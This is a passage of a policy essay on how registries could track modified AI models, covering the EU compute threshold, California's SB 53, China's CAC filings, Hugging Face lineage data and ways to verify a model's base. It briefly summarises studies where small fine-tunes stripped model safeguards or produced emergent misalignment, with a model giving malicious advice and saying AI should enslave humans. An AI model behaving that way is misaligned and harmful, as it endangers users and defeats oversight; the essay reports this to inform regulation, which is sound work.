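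An earlier draft of the guidelines addressed one version of this problem. Hacker and Holweg report that it would also have made a modifier a provider if the modification pushed the model's total training compute past 10²⁵ FLOP, the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a developer stops at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another firm adds 2 × 10²⁴. The second firm has used less than a third of the original compute, but the draft would have made it a provider because the total exceeds the threshold. The final guidelines' section on modifiers contains no such test.

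### Small changes with large effects

Experiments since 2023 have shown that small changes to a model often have substantial effects, so the amount of compute a change uses is not a reasonable guide to whether it should need an entry.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened models' safeguards, though by less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but the second result was an early warning that a modifier could make a model less safe without meaning to.

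In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then began giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so in about a fifth of its answers to a chosen set of questions. Later that year, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same kind of effect with a single very small adapter, and in models with only half a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it, so a small change can also make a model safer.

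The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory concerns fake images of real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants for making such images. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Making a variant required as few as 20 pictures of the victim and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

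Download counts don't show how many images people made, and none of these studies shows what share of all small modifications is harmful. Most are probably as harmless as the law firm's. But the harmful ones fall so far below the one-third threshold that no plausible adjustment to it would catch them. Even if the threshold were a thousand times lower, the law firm's model would fall below it by a factor of 500, and a modification using ten training examples would fall below it by far more.

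The Commission's rule is reasonable if the original provider, though unable to foresee the effects of a very large modification, should perhaps foresee those of a small one. A company that releases the weights of a highly capable model knows that people will try to remove its safeguards, and it can account for this in its risk assessment. That puts the duty on one well-funded company instead of thousands of small ones. But only providers of models with systemic risk have to make such an assessment, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the example falls below the 10²⁵ threshold. The original provider's assessment also wouldn't show which dangerous variants exist, as a registry is meant to do.

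EU law now deals with some deepfake models in another way. According to Mayer Brown, the 2026 amendments ban AI systems that, without consent, depict identifiable people's intimate parts or show those people in sexually explicit activities. They also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban depends on a system's purpose and whether it has reasonable safety measures, not on training compute. Because it applies to AI systems, it's less clear whether it covers someone who only uploads an adapter file.

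### Measuring the change in behaviour

An office could test how differently a modified model behaves, regardless of how it was modified. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to measure the difference. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published this outside study, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

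The first method compares capability profiles. Testers score each model in four broad areas of cognitive ability, using tasks of increasing difficulty, and add up the differences. If the original scores 3, 4, 2 and 3, and the modified model scores 3, 4.5, 2 and 2.7, the total difference is 0.8. An office could use the largest difference instead, here 0.5, but Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the total because successive changes in the same direction add up. If each of five modifiers raised one score by 0.2, the last model would be 1.0 away from the first. The office could detect such a chain of small modifications if it knew the lineage and compared the last model with the original instead of its immediate parent.

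The second method compares individual answers. Both models take the same multiple-choice test, and a formula corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

Suppose each question has four options and each model gets 70% right. Two unrelated models would both be right on 49% of questions (0.7 × 0.7). They would both be wrong on 9%, and would pick the same one of the three wrong options on a third of those, or 3% of all questions. Expected agreement is thus 52%. If the original and the modified model agree on 76% of questions, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Identical models that commit to one answer per question would score 1, and unrelated models would score 0. The full version of κ is more informative because it also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

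The two methods can give opposite results. A modified model might get as many questions right as before, but different ones, so its profile would stay the same while κ fell. Another might answer every question as before except the hardest, which it now solved. Its κ would barely change, but its profile would show a gain in ability that an office might well want to know about. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles for general-purpose models because the answer comparison depends heavily on the choice of questions.

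Capability profiles have a serious weakness for an AI registry, because a model that has lost its safeguards may reason just as well as before and differ only in what it is willing to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a "propensity profile" but leave it for later work. Without one, the test could miss the models that Qi and Betley's teams produced. Comparing answers could catch them if the questions included dangerous requests, although the formula was designed for multiple-choice tests, where refusal isn't usually an option.

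Both methods would also flag some harmless or helpful changes. If a modifier deleted a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, the model's scores might drop sharply even though it would be safer than the original. An entry recording the improvement might be useful, but there would be little reason to require it.

Testing takes more work than applying the compute formula. Pacchiardi and colleagues call it "moderately burdensome" and look for signs of a large change that are easier to check, such as the money spent, the amount and variety of data, or how coarsely the weights are rounded. Compute isn't a suitable measure for every method, because rounding the weights or merging two models by averaging uses almost none.

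They propose experiments to find out which signs reliably predict a change in a model's profile. Researchers would take several models, apply one method at different strengths, and measure how much each profile changed. For compression, they might store the weights at 8, 6 and 4 bits each. If the number of bits reliably predicted the change in the profile, an office could set its threshold in bits, and modifiers wouldn't need to run tests. Each popular method would need its own study, partly because removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. If safeguards behave like skills, a single threshold for all fine-tuning would be either too high to catch people who remove safeguards or too low for everyone else.

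Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model. They also decline to set a threshold for how different a model must be to count as new, which they regard as a policy choice. Without that threshold, a registry can't yet use either method to decide who must file.

### Scanning for consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold but also require the modifier to think through what could go wrong, which they call consequence scanning. They borrow this from a method engineers use to list the ways a product might fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. A modifier who found a major new risk would become a provider, however little compute the change took.

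They considered a stricter rule that would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until thorough testing showed otherwise. This rule best fits the evidence on small changes, but they rejected it because many modifiers lack the skills and money for such tests. They also rejected a rule based on compute alone. Under that rule, a company could fine-tune a highly capable model on hate speech and have no duty to assess the result, and the original provider might never learn that the new version existed.

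The result of the scan depends largely on the data and the setting. Well-curated industrial data would usually raise no concern. But data that under-represents some groups could lead a car insurer's chatbot to discriminate against customers, so even a small change could count as substantial. Hacker and Holweg would also be cautious about a model that a police force had fine-tuned if the new data could affect people's legal rights. They apply the scan even to changes that don't alter the weights. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would pass, but connecting it to a nuclear oversight agency's files might not.

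They don't count every serious danger, though. Suppose a factory's AI assistant consults an outdated manual and a worker is injured. Testers would probably check the assistant's answers against the same manual and find nothing wrong. Hacker and Holweg would leave this case to the law of negligence, which gives the factory a reason to use the right manual. A registry could likewise require entries only where knowing about the model would help someone prevent or trace the harm.

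A scan costs far less than a full set of tests, and it would catch many changes that the compute threshold misses. Someone who fine-tunes a model on 20 photographs of a neighbour would almost certainly see the risk. But a scan can find only the risks that people think of. Hacker and Holweg themselves cite emergent misalignment as a reason not to judge a change's risk by its size, yet that effect is unexpected almost by definition. If harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, a modifier can inspect every document, honestly report no concerns and still release a less safe model.

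A modifier also has a reason not to scan its own model very carefully, because the result could give it more work. Hacker and Holweg expect firms to organize their work to avoid becoming providers, and even say they should. Their example of a fine-tuned model that falsely accuses a law professor is also easier to judge in hindsight. They argue that a scan would have found news reports naming real people in the training data, which would have made the change substantial. That seems right, but a busy firm might have written "public news articles" on its form without checking further.

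One part of their proposal looks too generous. They would treat a change as insubstantial if it reduces several risks and increases only one, provided that the reduced risks matter most for the model's intended purpose. A change that made a medical chatbot more accurate and fairer, but also more willing to explain how to make a nerve agent, could then count as insubstantial. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that general-purpose models may have no intended purpose to weigh the risks against.

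### Changes that the developer planned for

The AI Act already contains a test for "substantial modification", but it applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider assesses whether it meets the legal requirements. A later change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in that assessment and the change either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

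CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, considers how a retailer might change a system it bought to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, that is probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system periodically on the latest year of applications, even though this might shift the rankings of some groups. The same is true if it just lowers the cut-off score through the vendor's settings page.

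In another case, a hospital uses one system to estimate how risky an operation will be, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor makes a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. Judged alone, the update probably isn't substantial. But the second system now receives scores that its makers never tested it on, and it may miss a patient who is getting worse. A test that compares one model with its predecessor won't reveal this kind of harm.

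A registry could borrow the idea of planned changes by letting the developer of a base model list routine modifications in its own entry, such as translation or rounding the weights to 8 bits. Modifiers who stayed within the list wouldn't have to file. That would spare many small firms from filing, and the company that knows the model best would write the list. But CERRE notes that providers of high-risk systems can choose how broadly to define their first assessment, which affects who does the work later. A developer that wanted more customers would have a similar reason to write a broad list.

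The test also needs something to compare the change with. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment for a defined purpose, so the high-risk rules can't simply be carried over. There is also little experience to learn from, because the 2026 amendments postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

### California's running total

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, counts compute differently from the EU guidelines. It covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies.

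Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes it a frontier model, but under a one-third rule the fine-tuning would be too small to count. A running total is easy to calculate and prevents a developer from splitting training into stages to stay under the threshold.

The law does much less about modifications by other people, because it defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A student who strips the safeguards from a frontier model in an afternoon seems to fall outside that definition, even though the model is far above the compute threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model isn't covered either, because its training took only about a sixteenth of the necessary compute.

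SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the law doesn't define that phrase. Developers will have to interpret it themselves at first, and they may settle on a meaning that suits them, much as Japanese examiners came to read "extremely easily" as "easily".

### Setting a bar that follows risk

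Each test makes different mistakes:

| Test | Cost to the modifier | Likely to miss | Likely to catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third rule | Very low if the original figure is known | Removed safeguards, merged models, chains of smaller changes | Long training on harmless data |
| Capability profiles | Moderate, because someone has to test both models | Models with the same skills and fewer scruples | Harmless gains in skill, deletion of dangerous knowledge |
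| Comparing answers | Moderate, depending on the questions | Changes that the questions don't cover | Different but equally harmless mistakes |
| Compute plus consequence scan | Low to moderate | Harm that the modifier doesn't foresee or prefers to ignore | Sensitive data in careful hands |
| List of planned changes | Very low for changes on the list | Side effects on other systems, overly generous lists | Harmless changes that nobody thought to list |
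| Running total of compute | Very low | Dangerous changes by small modifiers | Large models with little new risk |

The one-third rule sets a high threshold partly because crossing it is expensive: a provider has to write documentation, adopt policies and possibly test for catastrophic risks. A light-touch registry would require much less, so its threshold could be much lower. It would make little sense, though, for modifiers to spend more on finding out whether they must file than on filing. If 10,000 modifiers a year each spent ten minutes on a form, and their time was worth $60 an hour, the forms would cost them $100,000 in total. If each had to run $2,000 of behavioural tests to find out whether to file, the tests would cost $20 million. These prices are invented, but the gap would remain large at any likely figures.

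That favours a threshold based on facts that modifiers already know. A legislature could require an entry when someone makes a modified model available to others and at least one further condition holds. For example, the modifier might have set out to weaken the model's refusals, trained it to imitate a real person, or used data about weapons. Another condition could be high total compute across the model's whole lineage, which would cover the five firms in the chain. Two officials would usually agree on whether a model met conditions like these, but they might disagree on whether a change was "significant".

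The requirement to file an entry should probably not depend on whether the modified model is general-purpose. Under the EU guidelines, a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks isn't general-purpose, however much compute it took to train. Fine-tuning a broad model until it can only design toxins might therefore take it outside the regime altogether. Hacker and Holweg make a milder version of this point about models that only write code, which can still affect hospitals, banks and power grids.

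A list of conditions would still miss modifiers who accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it on harmless data. The registry could cover some of these cases by requiring an entry for any modified model that many people use, whatever its training data. Modifiers would then have to file even if they didn't know that anything had gone wrong. Private experiments would stay exempt. Models that a company uses only in-house are harder to classify. The EU guidelines count a general-purpose model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to serving customers or that affects people's rights, and a registry could use the same test.

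The shop that retrains its adapter every Monday could then file once, if it had to file at all. Its entry would cover later versions as long as the shop trained them on the same kind of data for the same purpose. If the shop started using the adapter to decide which customers could buy on credit, it would need a new entry, even if that week's training was no longer than usual.

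## AI registries that already take entries with little review

China has kept official registers of AI services since 2022. Companies whose apps run on a generative model already on file go through a lighter procedure than companies that offer a new model to the public. The lighter procedure is a little like a utility-model system, since a smaller product faces less checking. But officials still review the product, and a company that fine-tunes the model may no longer qualify for the lighter procedure.

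Both procedures are based on the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The measures apply to anyone who offers the public in China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use such tools without offering them to the public.

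The filing duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". In practice, that covers all typical chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise.

### Filing a new model

Suppose Lin runs a tutoring company in Guangzhou and has trained her own model to help children with homework. She needs a full filing, and an undated guide from the city's industry bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps. She gets a form from the provincial internet office, tests the model herself and writes a safety assessment report. She also submits information about her training data, the rules her staff used to label it, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

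Officials also want to try the model, so Lin gives them two kinds of test account, with and without her extra content filter. Comparing the two would show how much of the model's good behaviour comes from the filter. The provincial office reads the papers and tests the model's safety. If it isn't satisfied, Lin corrects the papers or adjusts the model and submits again. Otherwise the case goes to the national office, which reviews the papers again and makes its own technical assessment. Lin then either receives a filing number or has to start again.

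Scholars have disagreed about whether this is a registration or a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that lawyers had observed many firms only having to register their safety assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thought the system was closer to licensing, because regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them.

Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise tried to settle the question by interviewing several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. They described repeated rounds of official testing and further fine-tuning, and expected the tests to focus on forbidden content. Their accounts conflicted in places, for example on whether provincial offices ran tests or just forwarded documents, and the procedure kept changing. But the Guangzhou guide describes the same cycle of testing and resubmission, so Sheehan's reading fits the full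 filing better. Lin's filing gives her permission to launch, and registration without examination is poorly suited to granting that permission.

Nobody outside the government can calculate a refusal rate, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. The Chinese news site 36kr estimated in May 2024 that the country had 305 models and that about 45% of them had completed registration. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have planned to launch them. Even excluding those 60, more than 100 models had not completed registration. The estimate doesn't show how many of these were stuck in testing and how many had never applied.

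### Registering an app that calls a filed model

Now suppose that Lin trains no model, and her app passes each child's question to another company's filed model. Under the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, the local internet office registers apps and functions that "directly call" a filed model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or by other means.

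Companies already design products around this distinction. AppInChina's commercial guide, *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, explains how a foreign firm can build its Chinese app on a filed model so that it probably needs only the registration.

Lin doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report for a registration. Otherwise, the Guangzhou guide lists the same documents and steps for both procedures, so she may still have to supply blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts. The guide doesn't make clear which official tests, if any, she would avoid by registering.

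Zhu and Lü (2026), two lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, describe a narrower purpose in *企业AI备案了吗？*. They say the office mainly wants to know who runs the app, which model it calls, what it offers and how the operator will keep it safe. Even on that account, registration goes beyond a formality check, because Lin has to explain how she will handle harmful answers. The Japanese official who checks Sato's laundry clip only has to see that it is an article with a shape.

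The lighter route lets officials ask less about Lin's app because somebody has already tested the base model that writes its answers. This reasoning holds only while the app runs the tested model.

Once Lin has registered, she must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently in the app or on its product page. A parent who sees a bad answer can then find out which model produced it. This shows the public one step of the model's lineage, but not any earlier base model it was derived from.

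### Where a fine-tuned model goes

Lin might next fine-tune the filed model on several years of her tutors' corrections. The CAC's November notice doesn't mention fine-tuning, and the words "directly call" leave it unclear whether her app would still qualify for the lighter route.

Zhu and Lü report that no public rule sets a numerical threshold for how much fine-tuning requires a full filing. They say a company can usually write prompts, connect the model to a collection of documents, or set the format of its answers without changing the model's filing status. Substantial training or restructuring may change that status if it produces a model service that the company controls independently. They would consider whether the weights have changed, whether the model's abilities have changed substantially, who controls the model, and who is responsible for its output. A company that runs an unfiled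 open model on its own servers and offers it to the public would normally need a full filing even without fine-tuning.

If Lin downloads the weights, fine-tunes them and runs the result on her own servers, most of these factors point to a full filing. The answer is less clear if she sends her data to the original developer, which fine-tunes the model and hosts it for her. The weights have changed, but Lin doesn't control them. This is a law firm's reading, not an official test, so a local office could decide either case differently.

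China and the EU therefore treat small modifications differently. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few million words falls far below the EU's one-third compute threshold, but in China it may have to go through two levels of official review if it offers the model to the public. The Chinese approach is more likely to catch a small change that removes a model's safeguards, but filing a harmless change can take just as much work.

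It also gives Lin a reason to describe her fine-tuning as ordinary configuration. Or she might decide not to fine-tune the model, even if doing so would make it better at explaining fractions.

Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for AI projects on its own campus, comes closer to what a registry of modified models would need. Respondents state whether their project involves training a base model, fine-tuning one or building an application. Anyone who fine-tunes a model must name the base model, give its official website and state whether it comes from China or abroad. They also state whether the base model has a filing and, if so, who filed it, when, and under what number.

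The university also asks who will use the model, with boxes for fewer than 100 people, 100 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. Most of these questions are quick to answer, and an administrator could compare the filing number with the CAC's list. But the form has boxes for only one base model, so someone who had merged two would have to leave one out or improvise. It also records projects still in development, which the national rules generally do not cover.

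### How many services are on the lists

The CAC's lists are growing quickly:

| Date | Completed filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2024 totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and the 2025 totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The April figures come from Zhu and Lü, the June figures from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the August figures from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The October totals come from the CAC itself.

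These are counts of services and apps, so they don't show how many different models are in use. Several of the 955 registered apps may call the same model. The 133 filings that companies completed in September and October 2026 include three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion or character.

In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. The office has since approved far more filings. Companies completed 238 in 2024, 446 in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. These totals don't show how long applicants waited or whether the tests became shorter.

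Even at the 2026 pace of roughly 600 a year, filings are far fewer than the modified models that people publish. Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants for making fake images of real people, which are only one kind of modified model. An office that examined 600 a year would need about 58 years to get through those variants.

Local registrations have grown faster than full filings. Offices added 68 in May and June 2026, 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October, while full filings rose only from 120 to 133 over the same periods. More companies may have been adding AI to their apps, and they had more filed models to choose from. The increase also followed a national campaign against companies that hadn't filed.

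### Products that never registered

The CAC began the campaign in April 2026. The regulator's July statement on the first phase, *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第一阶段工作* (Xinhua, 2026), puts failure to file or register first in a list of problems that also includes weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. The regulator opened a channel for public complaints, and local offices also searched for offenders. Beijing's office, for example, combined companies' own checks with regular patrols and technical screening, and had some apps taken down.

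Altogether, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products. The two lists together held 1,586 entries at the end of June, so the campaign reached almost nine times as many products as companies had filed or registered. The total covers every kind of violation, not only missing entries, and the CAC hasn't said how many of the products lacked an entry or needed one.

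Zhu and Lü describe a company that put a filed model's question-and-answer function into its own product and wrongly assumed that the developer's filing was enough. During an inspection, the local office told the company that it had to complete a procedure of its own and correct the problem. The lawyers don't name the company but say such cases aren't isolated.

App stores may be more effective than inspections. According to the CAC's July statement, Huawei has added a check for AI filings and labels to its app store's review. If Lin can't get her app into the store without a number, she has a commercial reason to register, and the store makes the first check at little cost to the government. That commercial reason partly replaces the incentive an exclusive right gives an inventor. App store checks work less well for a product that people reach through a website.

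A store that checks numbers can catch a missing entry more easily than a false one. If Lin registered her fine-tuned model as a direct use of the filed model, her app would display a genuine number and might well pass. The CAC's published results from the campaign include no case of anyone giving false information about a base model.

The Chinese rules may also miss people who modify models but never run a service. Someone who uploads an adapter supplies a file that others download and use to generate text or images. It isn't obvious from the wording of the Interim Measures that the uploader offers a generative service to the public. A registry of modified models would have to cover such uploads expressly, because they are one of the main ways modified models spread.

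### The older algorithm register

China's closest parallel to a utility-model register is its older register of algorithms. In March 2022, the country began requiring companies to file their recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. A company had ten working days after launching a service to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed called this filing relatively easy and largely a formality. The register later expanded to include generative AI, so a company like Lin's would typically complete this filing before the full one.

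The three procedures differ most in what officials do before they issue a number:

| | Algorithm register | Full filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | An algorithm in an online service | A generative AI service for the public | An app that directly calls a filed model |
| **Safety documents** | Self-assessment | Assessment report, blocked keywords and test questions | Similar documents without the assessment report |
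| **Official check** | Largely a formality | Provincial and national review, with tests of the model | Local review, with an unclear amount of testing |
| **What the public sees** | A number and an outline of how the algorithm works | A filing number on an official list | A registration number, and the name of the filed model in the app |

The register with the lightest check has the most entries. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* analysed a spreadsheet of 3,739 generative AI tools from about 2,353 companies, as of April 2025. These entries appear to come from the algorithm register, since companies had completed only 302 full filings by the end of 2024. The list was growing by 250 to 300 entries a month, while full filings and local registrations together averaged about 180 a month in September and October 2026.

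The entries are hard to interpret, though, because one model can appear more than once. A company may file as the provider of a consumer service and again as the supplier of technology to other businesses. Baidu did this with its ERNIE model, according to Bit Wise.

Gradient Flow classed more than half of the 3,739 tools, or over 1,800, as foundation models, large general models on which others can build. That is about six times as many as 36kr had counted in the whole country a year earlier. Gradient Flow explains the number by saying that Chinese companies refuse to build on their competitors' technology. Some of the difference could come from duplicate entries, or from companies that fine-tuned an open model and filed it under a new name. The fields that Gradient Flow describes include the tool's name, company, province and function, but not its base model, so a reader of the spreadsheet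 couldn't tell a fine-tuned copy from a model trained from scratch.

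## What a registry could check when a modified model is filed

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosted 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, according to the counter on its *Models* page. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 1,145,805 models added in 2025, compared with 100,576 in 2022. Spending ten minutes on each of the 2025 uploads would take about 191,000 hours, or more than 100 full-time staff working for a year. That is a large workload, but China's patent office received nearly three times as many utility-model applications in 2024 as there were uploads in 2025, and gave them a preliminary examination.

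Full official review would be much harder. Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face by the summer of 2026 and was gaining 180 to 210 a day, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. At that rate, the number of new Qwen derivatives matches China's yearly total of completed full filings in about three days.

A registry could check the most downloaded models more closely than the rest, although a model with few users can still be dangerous. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year figures, reports that 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads over their lifetime. That 1.5% is about 44,000 models.

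### What modifiers already disclose

Uploaders can name a base model in a machine-readable tag. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. They counted 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, excluding adapters, merges and compressed versions. If a model has no recorded parent, its maker may have trained it from scratch or left out the tag.

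IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants across five generations, and some models in other family trees were nearly 40 generations below the original model.

Models further down the trees tend to be less well documented. About 67% of all models have a model card, the page on which an uploader describes the model, and nearly all models with a recorded relative have one. But a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated".

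Laufer and colleagues looked at 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the child had a different licence in about 15% of them. Most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified Gemma model to include the same terms. Yet when a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was usually Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. Once a modifier had named the base model, a registry's software could flag the mismatch immediately, but an official would still have to find out whether the modifier had separate permission.

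Even a permissive licence requires people to include its text when they redistribute a model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels lacked the full licence text. Software can easily detect this kind of omission.

Checking only that an entry is complete can achieve very little, though. Erfan and colleagues used a program to generate a standard record, called an AI bill of materials, from the page and files of each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every record had all its required fields, because these cover little more than the format, version and serial number. A registry that checked only for those fields would have accepted every model. But the fields for the model card, such as training data, limitations and test results, were only 19.5% complete on average, and about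 39% of the records named a dataset.

### One entry, field by field

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registries for the most advanced models. Developers would report information they mostly have already, including the model's size, training compute, data and test results, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. They would also report details of hardware and security. Those details would reveal little about a small modification, so an entry for a fine-tuned model could be much shorter.

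Suppose Lin, the owner of the tutoring company, downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters. She fine-tunes it on 5 million tokens of her tutors' corrections and publishes the weights. Her entry in an imaginary registry of modified models might look like this:

| Field | Lin's entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Filer | Her company's name and number | Software can look up the number |
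| Contact | An email address | Software can send a confirmation link |
| Base model | The name, version and file hash of the open model | Software can confirm that the model exists, but testing whether Lin used it requires access to both models |
| Type of change | Fine-tuning of all the weights | Requires both sets of weights |
| Data summary | 5 million tokens of corrections to mathematics answers, with pupils' names removed | Rests on Lin's word |
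| Training compute | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | Software can check the arithmetic, but the number of tokens rests on Lin's word |
| File hash | 9f2c…e41b | Requires the weights, after which software can check it |
| Tests run | Refused 485 of 500 dangerous requests, compared with 490 for the base model | Requires the weights or a way to query the model, and otherwise rests on Lin's word |

The compute figure comes from the formula in the EU guidelines: 6 × 8 billion × 5 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁷. Software can read the parameter count from the file and repeat the multiplication. But if Lin trained on the corrections three times and reported only one pass, the result would still match the reported figure.

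The data summary is the hardest part to check. If Lin forgot to remove the names of 50 pupils, the form wouldn't show it. Erfan and colleagues describe tools that record hashes of the data and details of the training as it happens, then sign the record. Some use special hardware to make the record harder to fake. These tools could help, but a modifier would have to use one from the start, and someone would still have to look at the data to check the summary.

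### Hashes and signatures

A file hash is a short code that software calculates from the entire contents of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code has 64 characters whether the file is a photograph or a 16-gigabyte model. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code.

If a school later downloads a file described as Lin's model, it can compare the file's hash with the one in her entry. A match means the school has the file Lin registered. The school can't use the hash to trace where her model came from, because a base model and its fine-tuned version have unrelated hashes.

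A hash mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as compression or conversion to another format. According to The AI Wire, people had published 28,531 conversions of Qwen models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers, and Qwen's own team had published only 54 of them. Since conversion changes the hash, a registry that relied on hashes alone couldn't connect these files to the originals.

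A digital signature connects the file to a person. Lin signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with her public key. This makes it hard for a stranger to file a harmful model in her name without stealing the key. The signature doesn't make the rest of her entry more reliable, since she can also sign false statements.

### Looking for the base model in the paperwork

The easiest way to check a model's declared lineage is to read the files that come with it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a search for base models' names in configuration files, where the relevant field often held a local folder path. When both the configuration file and the uploader's tag named a base model, the two agreed.

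Model cards can fill some of the gaps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a test on 2,055 links between derived models and their known base models, with the tags removed from the cards. The correct base model still appeared in the remaining text in 54.3% of cases, almost always before any other model.

The researchers also tried a program that learned from the connections among items on the site. They scored each method on a scale where 1 means the correct base model always comes first in the list of candidates. Using the cards alone scored 0.54, using the program alone scored about 0.55, and combining them scored 0.83. This could help a registry suggest a base model when an uploader has forgotten to name one. It's less useful against someone who is lying, because the same person writes the card and the entry.

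### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether two models started from different random weights. A neural network contains many small units, and swapping two of them, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. So when two teams train models separately, unit 57 in one model should be no more like unit 57 in the other than like any other unit there. If Lin fine-tuned the base model she named, corresponding units in the two models will probably still be alike.

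The test measures how similar the two models' matching units are, then shuffles the units and measures again many times. If the original arrangement scores higher than all 999 shuffled ones, the p-value is 0.001, because this would happen about once in 1,000 tries for unrelated models.

In one study, a test for whether two models are related identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairings of 21 open models. It still worked when one model had been heavily fine-tuned. A registry could choose the false-positive rate by setting the test's cut-off. For example, a cut-off of 0.001 would wrongly link about one unrelated pair in 1,000. That guarantee depends on assumptions about how the models were built and trained. A second version of the test compares how units respond to inputs, so it can handle different architectures and some attempts at disguise, but without the same guarantee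 of an exact error rate.

### Comparing the outputs

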